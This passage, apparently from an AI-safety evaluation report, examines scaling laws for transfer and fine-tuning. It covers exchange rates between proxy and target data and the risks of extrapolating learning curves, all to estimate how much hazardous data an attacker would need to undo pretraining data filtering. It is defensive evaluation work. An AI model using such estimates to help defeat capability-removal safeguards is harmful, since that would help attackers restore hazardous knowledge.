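This is 40% for the genome, 34% for the encyclopedia, 19% for the textbook, 9% for the emails and 3% for the mathematics papers. The genome now has the largest gap, as Barnett originally expected. The ranking still depends on the starting checkpoint, but a domain no longer counts as close just because there is little to learn from it.

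An evaluator who ranked hazardous domains by G alone could make the same mistake. A small G might mean that the model already has most of what it needs, so a few hazardous examples could be dangerous. It might also mean that the texts are mostly noise to any model, so even a large collection would add little. E helps distinguish these cases but is hard to estimate. For the encyclopedia, its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.81.

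### Converting loss into data

To get effective data from the law, let f₁ be the amount of target data used to fine-tune a pretrained model, and f₂ the amount that would bring an unpretrained model to the same loss. In Barnett's convention, p = 1 stands for no pretraining, which makes the bracket A + G. Setting the two losses equal gives

(A · p^−α + G) · f₁^−β + E = (A + G) · f₂^−β + E

E cancels, and rearranging gives

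f₂ = f₁ · [(A + G) / (A · p^−α + G)]^(1/β)

More pretraining makes the denominator smaller and f₂ larger, as it should.

Barnett starts from the same condition but prints the fraction as (A + G · p^−α) / (A + G), which is upside down and applies the pretraining factor to G instead of A. This fraction is always below 1 once pretraining begins, so pretraining would make target data less valuable. For the encyclopedia at the last checkpoint, the multiplier would be 0.93. Barnett does not use this equation afterwards, so the error does not affect his fitted values.

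In the corrected formula, the data multiplier f₂ / f₁ does not depend on f₁. If pretraining makes 100 tokens worth 10,000, it makes 100,000 tokens worth 10 million. Under the 2021 law, the multiplier falls by a factor of about 6.6 with every tenfold increase in fine-tuning data. If an evaluator measures a multiplier of 500 with 1,000 tokens, the transfer-gap law predicts 500 with a million tokens, whereas the 2021 law predicts about 3.

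The disagreement is about how pretraining affects the slope of the learning curve. The transfer-gap law has a single β, so pretraining lowers the curve without changing how steeply the excess loss falls. The 2021 law and three of the heart-rhythm fits by Li and colleagues imply that pretraining also changes the slope, but in opposite directions.

Barnett's results do not settle the matter, because he assumed a single β for each dataset and pretrained every model for at least 256 steps. If the slope changes early in pretraining and then stays the same, both laws could be right about the models they describe. Theorists are still working out when pretraining makes learning faster and when it only provides a head start. Shabanzadeh and Wu (2026), in *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*, point out that earlier analyses of simple regression models do not explicitly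 identify when transfer gives a strictly better rate of improvement than a single dataset.

### What the encyclopedia's pretraining was worth

A more basic problem is that the formula predicts implausibly high losses for a model trained from scratch. For the encyclopedia, A + G is 287, so the predicted loss without pretraining is 217 nats after fine-tuning on 10 tokens and 122 nats after 1,100. Both are more than ten times the loss from guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens, which is ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats.

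The implausible losses lead to an implausible multiplier of about 4 × 10¹⁶. Both result from p^−α, which rises steeply as p falls toward 1, far below the 256 steps where Barnett's measurements begin. The image law fails in the same way. With one rendered image and 25,000 photographs, it predicts an error rate above 2, when the maximum is 1. Neither fit can show how much pretraining helps compared with no pretraining.

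Comparing two checkpoints avoids this problem, since the law then needs values of p only within the measured range. For the first and last checkpoints, the multiplier is

[(A · 256^−α + G) / (A · 143,000^−α + G)]^(1/β) = (7.54 / 2.62)^(1/0.123) ≈ 5,400

So the first checkpoint would need roughly 5,000 times as much encyclopedia text as the last to reach the same loss. The ratio inside the brackets is only 2.9, and raising it to the power 8.1 accounts for nearly all of the difference.

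That power makes the answer very sensitive to β, whose 95% interval runs from 0.096 to 0.151. With the other values fixed, the low end gives a multiplier of about 60,000 and the high end about 1,000. This range probably overstates the uncertainty, because Barnett estimated the constants together and a higher β usually goes with a higher loss floor, E. If the predicted losses at 100 tokens are held fixed, pairing the low ends of the intervals for β and E gives about 10,000, and pairing the high ends gives about 2,700. A proper interval would require repeating the calculation for each of Barnett's 4,000 resampled fits.

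The multiplier also extrapolates far beyond the fine-tuning data. The first checkpoint would need about 54,000 tokens to match the last checkpoint fine-tuned on 10, but Barnett never used more than 1,100. Kotha and Liang avoid this problem by estimating effective data only within the range of their reference curve. Starting from a later checkpoint would do the same here. The checkpoint at about 1,000 steps needs 69 times as much data as the last, so 10 tokens correspond to 690, which is within the measured range. Even then, varying β across its interval with everything else fixed gives multipliers from 31 to 226.

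### Why flat curves magnify errors

If the excess loss is proportional to f^−β, multiplying it by a factor k is equivalent to multiplying the amount of data f by k^(−1/β). A 10% error in the excess loss therefore changes the estimated amount of data by a factor of 1.5 for the cat genome, 2.2 for the encyclopedia and 5 for the mathematics papers. In Barnett's cross-validation, the law's typical error on held-out encyclopedia losses was about 0.13 nats. At the last checkpoint and 1,100 tokens, an error of that size changes the estimated amount of data by a factor of about 2.5.

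For the mathematics papers, the multiplier between the first and last checkpoints is about 3 × 10²³. Each doubling of the fine-tuning data lowers the excess loss by only 4%, so no realistic amount of mathematical text would make up for the missing pretraining. The multiplier is about 50 for the genome, 260,000 for the textbook and 1.2 million for the emails. These values reflect how weakly fine-tuning data reduces the loss at least as much as they reflect how strongly pretraining does.

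The training recipe introduces errors of the same kind. Developers usually lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) towards the end of training. Kotha and Liang found that lowering it only over the last tenth of training, instead of throughout, made mathematical target data 28 times as efficient. Barnett's earlier checkpoints come from the middle of a single run, before the learning rate had finished falling. Some of the apparent value of later pretraining could therefore come from the lower learning rate. The error might also go the other way, because an unfinished checkpoint can be easier to fine-tune.

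It is safer for evaluators to report the measured loss first, then the converted amount of data with a range. A finding that a proxy-trained model falls 0.1 nats short of some level is fairly solid, but the claim that an attacker would need 50 times as much data to reach that level may depend almost entirely on the second decimal place of β.

### Other forms of the law

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, used a simpler law with no gap:

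L = A · X^−α · D_f^−β + E

D_f is the amount of fine-tuning data and X is either the model size or the amount of pretraining data. They pretrained bilingual models with 1 to 16 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on translation and summarisation with up to 25 million examples. To study pretraining, they used checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter models.

If the transfer gap is zero, more pretraining data can always make up for less target data, and vice versa. Doubling the pretraining data then lowers the loss as much as multiplying the target data by 2^(α/β). The published exponents give these multipliers for fine-tuning by updating all the weights, by training small added matrices (LoRA), and by training only a short sequence of artificial input vectors (prompt tuning).

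| Task | All weights | LoRA | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 2.6 | 4.7 | 17 |
| English–Chinese translation | 2.3 | 150 | 10,000 |
| Summarisation | 2.4 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

The multiplier of 10,000 is so large because β is only 0.015 with prompt tuning. Extra examples barely help, so it takes a huge number of them to match the effect of extra pretraining, even if that pretraining didn't teach the model much Chinese. Rounding in the published exponents alone would allow any value from about 6,000 to 18,000. When fine-tuning changes all the weights, the multipliers are modest and similar across tasks. An evaluator who fine-tunes with LoRA to save money would therefore get a very different multiplier from an attacker who trains the whole model.

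Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, pretrained image models with 2.5 to 38 million parameters and fine-tuned them on four image datasets. In their law, the error is a floor plus separate power-law terms for pretraining data, model size and fine-tuning data. Because these terms are added rather than multiplied, a shortage of one input adds error that the other inputs cannot remove.

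This changes the conversion into data. Suppose that, under an additive law, the fine-tuning term is 3 · f^−0.2 nats and a weaker model has 0.3 nats of extra loss because of shorter pretraining. To match the stronger model, the weaker one needs about 13 times as much fine-tuning data when the stronger model is fine-tuned on 1,000 tokens, and about 146 times as much when it is fine-tuned on 10,000. At 100,000 tokens, the stronger model's fine-tuning term has fallen to 0.3 nats, so no finite amount of data would let the weaker model match it.

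Some of the exponents Yang and colleagues fitted are hard to believe. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the pretraining exponent was 10.1 for the error rate but 0.67 for the loss, and the model-size exponent for the loss was 25.4, which would mean that doubling the model divides the model-size term by about 45 million. They suggest that performance jumps because the pictures are simple. More likely, the term was too small to measure across four model sizes, so the fit could have produced almost any large exponent.

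Mikami and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect a multiplicative law in some cases and an additive law in others. If fine-tuning can change the whole network, pretraining only determines where it starts, and enough target data can correct any error that pretraining left, which leads to a multiplicative law. If part of the network stays frozen, its errors remain, which leads to an additive law. Their proof covers a simplified two-layer network, so it is suggestive but not conclusive for language models.

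Zhang and colleagues' comparison does not support this. They fitted both laws and tested them on held-out results. For pretraining data, the average errors on English–German translation were 0.0068 for the multiplicative law and 0.0069 for the additive one. The additive law did better on two of the three tasks when they updated all the weights, and the multiplicative law did better on two of the three with LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen. This is the reverse of what the theory predicts, but the differences are too small to mean much. Their results on model size support the multiplicative law somewhat more, with average errors of 0.0048 against 0.0079 for English–German, although the additive law did slightly better on summarisation.

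They also could not have seen a transfer gap easily, because their pretraining data ranged only from 84 to 283 billion tokens, about a threefold increase. Over that range, a curve that is starting to level off looks much like one that is not. Barnett's checkpoints covered a range of more than 500-fold, and the 95% interval for G on the encyclopedia was 2.34 to 3.05, well above zero.

Under all these laws, both kinds of data help, with diminishing returns. Pretraining has a limit only under a law with a gap or an additive law, and target data can fully make up for weak pretraining only under a multiplicative law. The laws also lead to different advice, with Zhang and colleagues concluding that a larger model helps fine-tuning more than extra pretraining data does, and Yang and colleagues concluding that pretraining data matter most.

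The second disagreement affects developers who rely on a model's limited exposure to hazardous material. If the additive form holds, a weakness left by pretraining could remain after any amount of fine-tuning, whereas under the multiplicative form an attacker with enough data can always overcome it, as happened when Maiwald and colleagues restored the filtered protein models. A developer can check which form applies by fine-tuning a weaker and a stronger checkpoint on increasing amounts of the same data. The difference in loss between them stays constant under an additive law and shrinks under a multiplicative one. In Barnett's fit for the encyclopedia, it falls from 3.7 nats at 10 tokens to 2.1 at 1,100.

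## How much proxy data equals one unit of target data

The transfer laws measure the value of pretraining, but an attacker and the evaluator start from the same pretrained model and differ only in their fine-tuning data. The evaluator therefore needs the data exchange rate, which is the number of proxy examples that have the same effect as one target example.

### Two learning curves from the same model

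To measure the rate, researchers would fine-tune some copies of a model on increasing amounts of target data and others on increasing amounts of proxy data, then score them all on the target test. If 1,000 target examples and 20,000 proxy examples lead to the same loss, the rate at that point is 20 proxy examples per target example. Effective data transferred (D_T) also compares two curves, but both models train on target data and only one is pretrained. A large D_T therefore means that the pretrained model needs little target data, not that proxy data could replace it.

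The number of proxy examples that equal one target example is constant only if the two loss curves have the same shape. Suppose the excess loss is y^−0.2 after y target examples and x^−0.1 after x proxy examples. The losses are equal when x = y², so matching ten times as much target data takes a hundred times as much proxy data, and the number of proxy examples per target example rises tenfold.

The curves can also level off at different losses, since proxy data cannot teach facts that they do not contain. Suppose that, with data counted in thousands of examples, the excess loss is y^−0.2 for target data and 0.5 + x^−0.2 for proxy data. The rate then climbs very quickly:

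| Target examples | Proxy examples for the same loss | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32,000 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 26 million | 2,600 |
| 32,000 | no amount is enough | infinite |

Anyone who measured the rate at 1,000 examples and applied it at 10,000 would undervalue the attacker's data about eightyfold.

*-CFQ* (2020) measured such a case in a task where a model turns questions into database queries. As the researchers added more questions from two related domains, the error levelled off at about 2% for one domain and 3% for the other, regardless of how many target questions the training set contained. Target questions alone reached those error rates with 50,000 and 30,000 examples, respectively. Beyond those points the exchange rate was effectively infinite, and once the training set held 200,000 target questions, adding related ones brought no improvement.

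The rate also depends on which subject is the proxy and which is the target. A pharmacology textbook teaches some chemistry, but a chemistry textbook doesn't list drug doses, so chemistry could be a poor proxy for pharmacology even if pharmacology were a good proxy for chemistry.

### Other programming languages as a proxy for Python

The 2021 study of transfer to Python included something close to a proxy test. Hernandez and colleagues made code in other languages (mostly C, Java, JavaScript and C++) half of the pretraining data, then fine-tuned on Python as before. In their law for D_T, this raised k from 1.9 × 10⁴ to 2.1 × 10⁵ and lowered α from 0.18 to 0.096. Dividing one law by the other shows how much the other languages helped:

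D_T (text and code) / D_T (text only) ≈ 11 · D_F^−0.084

With almost no Python for fine-tuning, the other languages multiplied effective data by about 11. For a model the size of GPT-3, that is an increase from 3.7 × 10⁸ to 4.1 × 10⁹ characters. With 300,000 characters of Python, the factor fell to about 4.

Hernandez and colleagues had expected a larger increase, but a factor of 11 would still lower the loss by about 20% if the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found for web text applies.

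The paper does not state how much of the other code, 240 billion characters in total, each model was trained on. If a GPT-3-sized model was trained on all of it exactly once, the code would have added the equivalent of 3.7 billion characters of Python, a rough ratio of 64 characters of other code to 1 of Python. For a model with 40 million parameters, the ratio would be about 1,600 to 1. The smaller model was probably trained on less of the code, which would lower its ratio, but the formula still implies that the same amount of proxy data replaces more target data for a larger model.

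*Scaling Laws for Code* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on two copies of 64 billion tokens of one programming language with models trained on one copy plus 64 billion tokens of another language. For six of the seven languages tested, adding another language was generally better than repetition. Adding C# lowered the loss on Java from 0.903 to 0.718. Python was the exception. Only Java did better than a second copy of Python, and it helped Python less than Python helped Java. Rust raised the loss on Python by 0.021.

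This comparison is with repeated target data, so it doesn't show how much proxy data equals one unit of fresh target data. It may be closer to an attacker's situation, since someone with a small hazardous dataset can train on it twice but can't easily get more.

### Traces of target data in the proxy set

Hernandez and colleagues worried that their English text might contain some Python. Before any fine-tuning, their larger text-only models predicted Python about as well as models trained from scratch on roughly 72 million characters of Python, an amount equal to 0.3% of the text. The web pages may have contained that much code.

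To check whether Python hidden in the pretraining text explained the earlier result, the researchers mixed in a known 0.3% of Python. If hidden Python had accounted for that result, with each character adding one character of effective data, this addition would have doubled the effective data. Effective data rose by a factor of 4.5 instead, and the researchers concluded that most of the effect was real transfer from English.

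The conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment does not show that the text was free of Python. Adding 72 million characters of Python raised effective data by 3.5 times that amount. If hidden Python had the same effect, it would have needed to make up only about 0.09% of the text to produce the original result. Most of that gain would still be due to the English, which made each character of Python worth more than it would have been alone, but without the hidden Python there might have been little transfer.

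A proxy dataset with 3 target characters in every 1,000 could perform several times better on the target than one with none. Evaluators who did not know about these traces would attribute the improvement to the proxy material, so they would set the exchange rate too low and underestimate what pure target data would add. The 4.5 figure comes from pretraining on billions of characters, and we should not expect the same number in a short fine-tuning run, but it is a good reason to search a proxy dataset for target material before taking measurements.

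### Biology without medicine

The largest test of neighbouring data as a substitute is in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), which trained language models on educational web pages with medical text removed but biology left in. Medicine stood in for dangerous knowledge because the models were too small to show dangerous capabilities.

The study used two filtering methods. Document filtering drops every page that a classifier labels as medical. Token filtering works within a page. In its strictest form, it replaces each medical word or phrase with a placeholder and never trains the model to predict the placeholder.

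To express the damage as a single number, they matched losses to compute:

1. Train unfiltered models of increasing size and plot their loss on medical articles against training compute, with both axes logarithmic.
2. Train a model on filtered data with compute C_f and record its loss on the same articles.
3. Read off the compute C_b at which an unfiltered model has that loss.
4. Divide C_f by C_b to get the slowdown.

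For models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with the strict form of token filtering. This means that the token-filtered model, trained on everything except medicine, predicted medical articles no better than an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. The slowdown grew with scale, so additional non-medical text was an increasingly poor substitute for medical text.

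The 7,000 figure is less certain than the 30. Rathi and Radford's models range from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Compute in their training setup grows roughly with the square of model size, so the smallest model used about a 900th as much as the largest. An unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the largest model's compute would have about 22 million parameters. The 7,000 figure therefore appears to depend on extending the baseline curve to about an eighth of the smallest model's compute, whereas the 30 is well inside the measured range.

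Loss may also exaggerate the gap. A model that has never had to predict the word "catheter" will give it a very low probability, whatever it understands about the body. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss favours their method, and they also tested the models on medical exam questions. Models from both kinds of filtering scored around chance on two of the exams, which were too hard to show much of the difference between a 30-fold and a 7,000-fold slowdown.

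The large difference between the two methods probably has the same cause as the result with added Python. Only about 23% of the web pages contain no medical tokens, so document filtering leaves behind many scattered medical phrases, which seem to be very valuable as training data. The figure of 30 partly reflects the value of this leftover medical text, not just the value of biology as a proxy for medicine.

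The boundary between medicine and biology also matters. Rathi and Radford's filter removed human physiology, virology, immunology and medical genetics as medical, and kept epidemiology, psychiatry and non-medical genetics. It therefore removed some of the biology that would help most with medicine. A proxy dataset that included physiology might have done much better.

### A compute equivalent is not a data equivalent

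The 7,000 is a ratio of compute, so it does not mean that one medical document is worth 7,000 biology documents. When developers increase compute efficiently, they enlarge the model and the dataset together. A 7,000-fold reduction in compute therefore means a model about 84 times smaller, trained on about 84 times fewer tokens.

At about 20 training tokens per parameter, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model would have read about 36 billion tokens, and the much smaller unfiltered model that matches it would have read about 430 million. If a tenth of those 430 million were medical, the smaller model would have reached the same loss with 43 million medical tokens and nine times as much other text. A 1.8-billion-parameter model would probably need fewer medical tokens to reach that loss, because larger models tend to learn more from each example. An attacker would have the larger model, and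 its exchange rate between filtered and medical tokens cannot be worked out from the compute figures.

Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning results show that data and compute equivalents can differ widely. They fine-tuned the filtered models on medical articles until their loss matched the unfiltered model's. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model needed about 9 times as many medical tokens as the document-filtered one, while the two models' compute slowdowns differed by more than 200-fold. The ninefold difference is more relevant to an attacker with limited data.

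### Exchange rates between medical scans

A study of medical scans estimates exchange rates directly. Lee, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging*, trained models to fill in hidden parts of CT, MRI and PET scans. For each of six kinds of scan, they first fitted a learning curve for a model trained only on that kind. They then trained on one kind, tested on another, and fitted a single new number, τ:

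L = E + C / (τ · T)^β

T is the amount of source data, and E, C and β come from the target's own learning curve. If τ is 0.5, then 1,000 source samples are worth 500 target samples, so the exchange rate, 1/τ, is 2 source samples per target sample. The values below come from the paper's breakdown of a 100,000-sample training budget.

| Source | Target | τ | Source samples per target sample |
|---|---|---|---|
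| Abdominal MRI | Abdominal CT | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| Abdominal CT | Abdominal MRI | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| Abdominal CT | Brain MRI (T2) | 0.35 | 2.9 |
| Brain MRI (T2) | Abdominal CT | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Head-and-neck CT | Head-and-neck PET | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| Abdominal CT | Head-and-neck PET | 0.04 | 25 |

CT is a fairly good proxy for PET when both show the same part of the body, and a very poor one otherwise. A label as broad as "CT" is therefore little help in estimating how much proxy data equals one unit of target data, and "biology" is hardly more specific.

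The differences between directions are less reliable. Elsewhere in the paper, Lee and colleagues give 0.56 for abdominal CT to MRI and 0.42 for MRI to abdominal CT, but the table has them in the opposite order. The same breakdown also implies that abdominal CT receives slightly more transfer than it gives (averages of 0.32 and 0.29), although they present it as a hub that helps most other domains.

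They acknowledge that their formula assumes a constant exchange rate between source and target data. A law fitted to budgets of 10,000 to 100,000 samples predicted the average loss at 200,000 to within about 1%, so a constant rate is workable over that range. The formula also gives source and target data the same loss floor, E, which means that enough source data can always replace target data. The method therefore could not have detected an infinite rate, where no amount of source data would be enough.

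Lee and colleagues also drew their "samples" repeatedly from only 150 to 500 scans of each kind, cropping a different region each time. At 100,000 samples from 500 scans, each scan appears about 200 times. The rates therefore compare amounts of training more than amounts of distinct data, and an attacker would be short of distinct data.

### Exchange rates between languages

Longpre and colleagues measured transfer between languages by training 2-billion-parameter models on half target language and half source language. They counted how many tokens each model needed to match a model trained on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone. If a bilingual model needs 63 billion tokens, it has trained on 31.5 billion tokens of each language. The 31.5 billion source tokens have then replaced 10.5 billion target tokens, an exchange rate of three source tokens per target token.

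On average, though, the source language slowed the model's learning, even between languages that share a script. In such cases there is no exchange rate, because the source data replaced no target data. The source language may still have taught the model something, but the two languages had to share one model's limited capacity, so data that would help on their own can hurt in a mixture. A rate measured by mixing proxy and target data may therefore differ from one measured by training on each separately.

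Across all language pairs, how much one language helped another was almost uncorrelated with how much the second helped the first (r = −0.11). Pairs that share both a language family and a script were more symmetric. Longpre and colleagues measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training signals.

They also built constant exchange rates into a scaling law by adding a weighted count of tokens from other languages to the number of target tokens. They then tested how well the law predicted losses for new mixtures. Target tokens alone explained 64% of the variation. Adding all other languages with one shared weight raised this only to 66%, but giving the three most common companion languages their own weights raised it to 82%. Constant rates can therefore be useful, but only if researchers measure them for particular pairs.

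### When the proxy changes the slope

In other experiments, a constant exchange rate between proxy and target data would miss the main effect. In *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition*, Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues (2026) studied models that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in high-energy collisions. They pretrained every model on about 25.6 million simulated jets and varied only the kinds of jet. They then fine-tuned the models on a ten-way classification task and measured how quickly the best model size grows with the compute budget.

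For models trained from scratch, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.517. Pretraining on ordinary jets from quarks and gluons lowered the loss but barely changed the exponent (0.526). Adding jets from the decay of hypothetical heavy particles to the pretraining set reduced the exponent to 0.224. These added jets have two or more cores of energy, like most classes in the final task, whereas ordinary jets have one. With the better-matched pretraining, the best use of the compute budget was to train a smaller model on more target data.

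Uslu and colleagues did not measure how many pretraining jets equal one target jet. The jets they added were both more varied and closer to the target, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Even a measured rate may not hold for other model sizes or amounts of data if a proxy can change how performance scales. Simple theory also gives reason for caution. Shabanzadeh and Wu find that in ridge regression, a basic linear method, combining source and target data improves the rate of learning over using either alone only when the amount of source data is within a certain range.

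*Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) compared 52 open language models whose pretraining mixtures are public, and found that the slope of the scaling curve differed between mixtures. On HumanEval, a test of Python programming, the exponent on pretraining data was 0.45 for a full mixture and 0.18 for the same mixture without code. If both curves approach the same floor, increasing the full mixture tenfold has the same effect as increasing the code-free mixture about 300-fold.

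These are correlations across existing models, and some of the estimates are odd. On HumanEval, mathematics has a larger positive coefficient than code, at 1.34 against 0.47. The researchers warn that the models cover only a few distinct kinds of data mixture. They also estimate that some pairs of domains, such as code and science, help more together than separately. If so, the value of a proxy depends on what else the model was trained on, and adding up separate exchange rates, as Lee and colleagues do, would give the wrong total.

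### Exchange rates from data-mixing laws

Developers face a similar problem when they choose pretraining data. They use data-mixing laws to predict a model's loss on one domain from each domain's share of the training data. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the standard method, which is to train small or medium-sized models on many mixtures and fit a formula to their losses. If the formula includes both target and proxy data, it also gives an exchange rate between them. Suppose it predicts that a million more target tokens would lower the loss by 0.010 nats and a million more proxy tokens would lower it by 0.001. At that point, each additional target token lowers the loss as much as 10 additional proxy tokens.

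*Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) extends the method to a target domain that need not be part of the training mixture, which would suit an evaluator who has a hazardous test set but no hazardous training data. The evaluator could use such a law to find which of several proxies is most useful, but not to estimate how much target data a proxy is worth, because no model would have trained on target data. The law also keeps the exponents for model size and data fixed across mixtures, so it could not reproduce the change of slope that Hamidieh and colleagues report.

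For fine-tuning, *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) adapts the 2021 law in a way that comes closest to what evaluators need. It estimates that x examples from other domains are worth k · x^α target examples. If k is 10 and α is 0.5, then 10,000 proxy examples are worth 1,000 target examples, and a million are worth 10,000, so the number of proxy examples needed to match one target example rises from 10 to 100. The formula allows for diminishing returns but has no ceiling, so it cannot represent a proxy that lacks essential facts.

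The *D-CPT Law* (2024) covers continued pretraining, in which developers train an existing model further on a mixture of general and specialist text. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025) gives its formula for the loss on specialist text as

L = E + A/N^α + B · r^η / D^β + C/r′

Here N is model size, D is the total amount of training text, r is the share of specialist text, and r′ is r plus a small constant that keeps the last term finite when r is zero.

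If a developer adds general text while keeping the amount of specialist text fixed, D rises and r falls, so the third term shrinks and the last one grows. Once the last term grows faster than the third shrinks, adding general text raises the predicted loss, and no amount of it can replace more specialist text. The exchange rate in this formula can therefore be infinite, unlike in the formula for medical scans.

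The estimate is least reliable for models trained only on proxy data, which is the case where evaluators would most want to use it. For these models r = 0, so the last term depends heavily on the small constant in r′. Tests on mixtures that all contain some specialist text provide little information about that constant. Even a few runs with a very small share of target data would make the estimate much more reliable, provided that evaluators can obtain and handle the data safely.

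All of these rates also depend on how often the target data is repeated. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) examines how many times to repeat scarce target data when mixing it with plentiful general text. In one test, its formula gave 35 repetitions for a set of Wikipedia articles and 17 for a set of scientific papers, although a full search over mixtures found somewhat better settings. These results come from pretraining, and the best number of repetitions may differ in fine-tuning. But if an attacker can benefit from reusing each hazardous example many times, an exchange rate measured with a single pass over the target data will underestimate how much a small hazardous collection would add.

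## Extending a learning curve beyond the data that were measured

An evaluator who knows the exchange rate exactly may still need the height of the curve at an amount of data that nobody has trained on. In the earlier example, 5,000 hazardous examples were worth 100,000 proxy examples, but the measurements stopped at 10,000. Even if the proxy and target domains were the same, extending the curve tenfold could give a badly wrong estimate.

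### Why a good fit is weak evidence

To fit a curve, researchers choose a formula with a few unknown constants, such as L = B · D^−β + E, and have a computer search for the constants that bring it closest to the measured losses. The search can get stuck on poor values. To avoid this, Barnett started the search from a grid of initial guesses, and Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, first ran a grid search for a good starting point.

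On a plot with two logarithmic axes, a pure power law is a straight line. A curve with a floor gradually flattens, and some curves steepen, but over a short range they can all look straight. Suppose an evaluator has measured losses between 1,000 and 10,000 examples. With x in thousands of examples, these three formulas would fit about equally well:

- a pure power law, 3 · x^−0.1
- a power law with a floor, 1.5 + 1.5 · x^−0.23
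- a power law that steepens near 30,000 examples, 3 · x^−0.1 · (1 + (x/30)^5)^−0.1

| Examples | Pure power law | With a floor | With a late bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3,000 | 2.69 | 2.67 | 2.69 |
| 10,000 | 2.38 | 2.38 | 2.38 |
| 100,000 | 1.89 | 2.02 | 1.04 |

Between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, the curve with a floor stays within 0.023 nats of the pure power law, and the curve with a late bend stays within 0.001 nats. Ordinary variation between training runs could hide either difference. At 100,000 examples, the model's typical probability for the correct next token is 13% with the floor and 35% with the bend.

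A floor has little effect on a learning curve until the curve gets close to it, and a sharp bend has almost none until the curve reaches it. Missing the bend is more dangerous, because the evaluator would underestimate the attacker. A curve that looks flat may have reached its floor, or it may be about to drop, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*.

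### Predicting larger runs from smaller ones

A better test of a formula is to fit it to small runs and see how well it predicts larger ones. Barnett did this for the transfer-gap law and four variants, using the fictional encyclopedia. He set thresholds for the amounts of pretraining and fine-tuning data, fitted each formula to the runs below them, and used it to predict the runs above them. He repeated this with many combinations of thresholds.

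| Formula | Typical error on larger runs (nats) |
|---|---|
| Transfer-gap law | 0.126 |
| With a constant added to the fine-tuning data | 0.125 |
| With a constant added to the pretraining data | 0.615 |
| With a constant added to both | 0.534 |
| Without the loss floor E | 0.126 |

The variant that adds a constant to the pretraining data reduces to the original law when that constant is zero. With the best possible constants, it would therefore fit the small runs at least as well as the original, but it predicted the larger runs about five times worse. Its average error was almost the same whether Barnett squared the misses or not, so it seems to have missed by a similar amount nearly every time. The cause may be that the search found poor constants, rather than the formula itself, but an evaluator who relied on the forecast would have been just as wrong.

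The error of 0.126 nats is probably somewhat optimistic. Barnett tried many strengths of a penalty on large constants and reported the lowest error on the held-out runs, but a forecaster who hasn't seen the larger runs cannot choose the penalty that way. The error is also larger than the improvement of about 0.10 nats that his law predicts for the last checkpoint when the encyclopedia text doubles from 500 to 1,000 tokens.

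Removing the floor made no difference to the error, so these runs provide almost no evidence about whether a floor exists. But the floor matters a great deal far beyond the measured data. Barnett's fit puts it at 0.54 nats. A power law without a floor, drawn through the two ends of his curve for the last checkpoint, stays within 0.02 nats of that curve from 10 to 1,100 tokens and is still only 0.04 nats away at 11,000. At 300 million tokens, the length of the longest adversarial fine-tuning run that *Deep Ignorance* reports, his curve predicts 0.78 nats and the power law without a floor predicts 0.53.

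Barnett's curve can't be relied on at 300 million tokens. His largest fine-tuning set had 1,100 tokens, more than five orders of magnitude fewer, and his measurements span only two orders of magnitude. If the exponent is off by δ, every tenfold increase in data multiplies the error in the excess loss by 10^δ. Barnett's 95% interval for the encyclopedia's exponent, β, is about 0.03 wide on either side. An error of that size changes the predicted excess loss by about 7% after one tenfold increase and by about 40% at 300 million tokens.

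### Slow starts in fine-tuning

Learning curves for fine-tuning may start shallow and then steepen. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, fine-tuned 30 models with 100 million to 7 billion parameters on translation, summarisation and instruction-following, repeatedly doubling the number of examples from 200 to 1.6 million. The loss fell slowly at first, in what they call the pre-power phase, then fell faster and settled into an ordinary power law.

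Older laws cannot reproduce this. On logarithmic axes, a power law with a floor can only become flatter as data increase, and the same is true of the transfer-gap law for any given checkpoint. Lin and colleagues proposed a "rectified" law instead:

L(D) = B / (D_l + D^β) + E

D_l stands for what the model already learned about the task in pretraining. While D^β is much smaller than D_l, new examples add little to what the model knows, so the loss barely moves. Suppose D_l is 100, β is 0.5 and B is 200. The pretraining is then worth 10,000 examples, because 10,000^0.5 = 100, and the excess loss falls as follows:

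| Examples | Excess loss | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.82 | |
| 1,000 | 1.52 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 34% |
| 100,000 | 0.48 | 52% |

An evaluator who measured only the first two points and extended a straight line through them would predict an excess loss of 1.06 at 100,000 examples, more than twice the true value. This mistake is easy to make with a small dataset and makes the model look safer than it is.

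The rectified law fits the measured curves much better than an older law with the same number of constants, with an average error of 0.007 against 0.036. It predicts only slightly better. When Lin and colleagues fitted both laws using at most 1/512 of the data and predicted each model's loss on the full dataset, the average correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.59 for the rectified law and 0.52 for the older one. A cruder method reached 0.66. It starts with the largest available run, adds smaller runs until one departs from a straight line, and extends the line through the runs kept.

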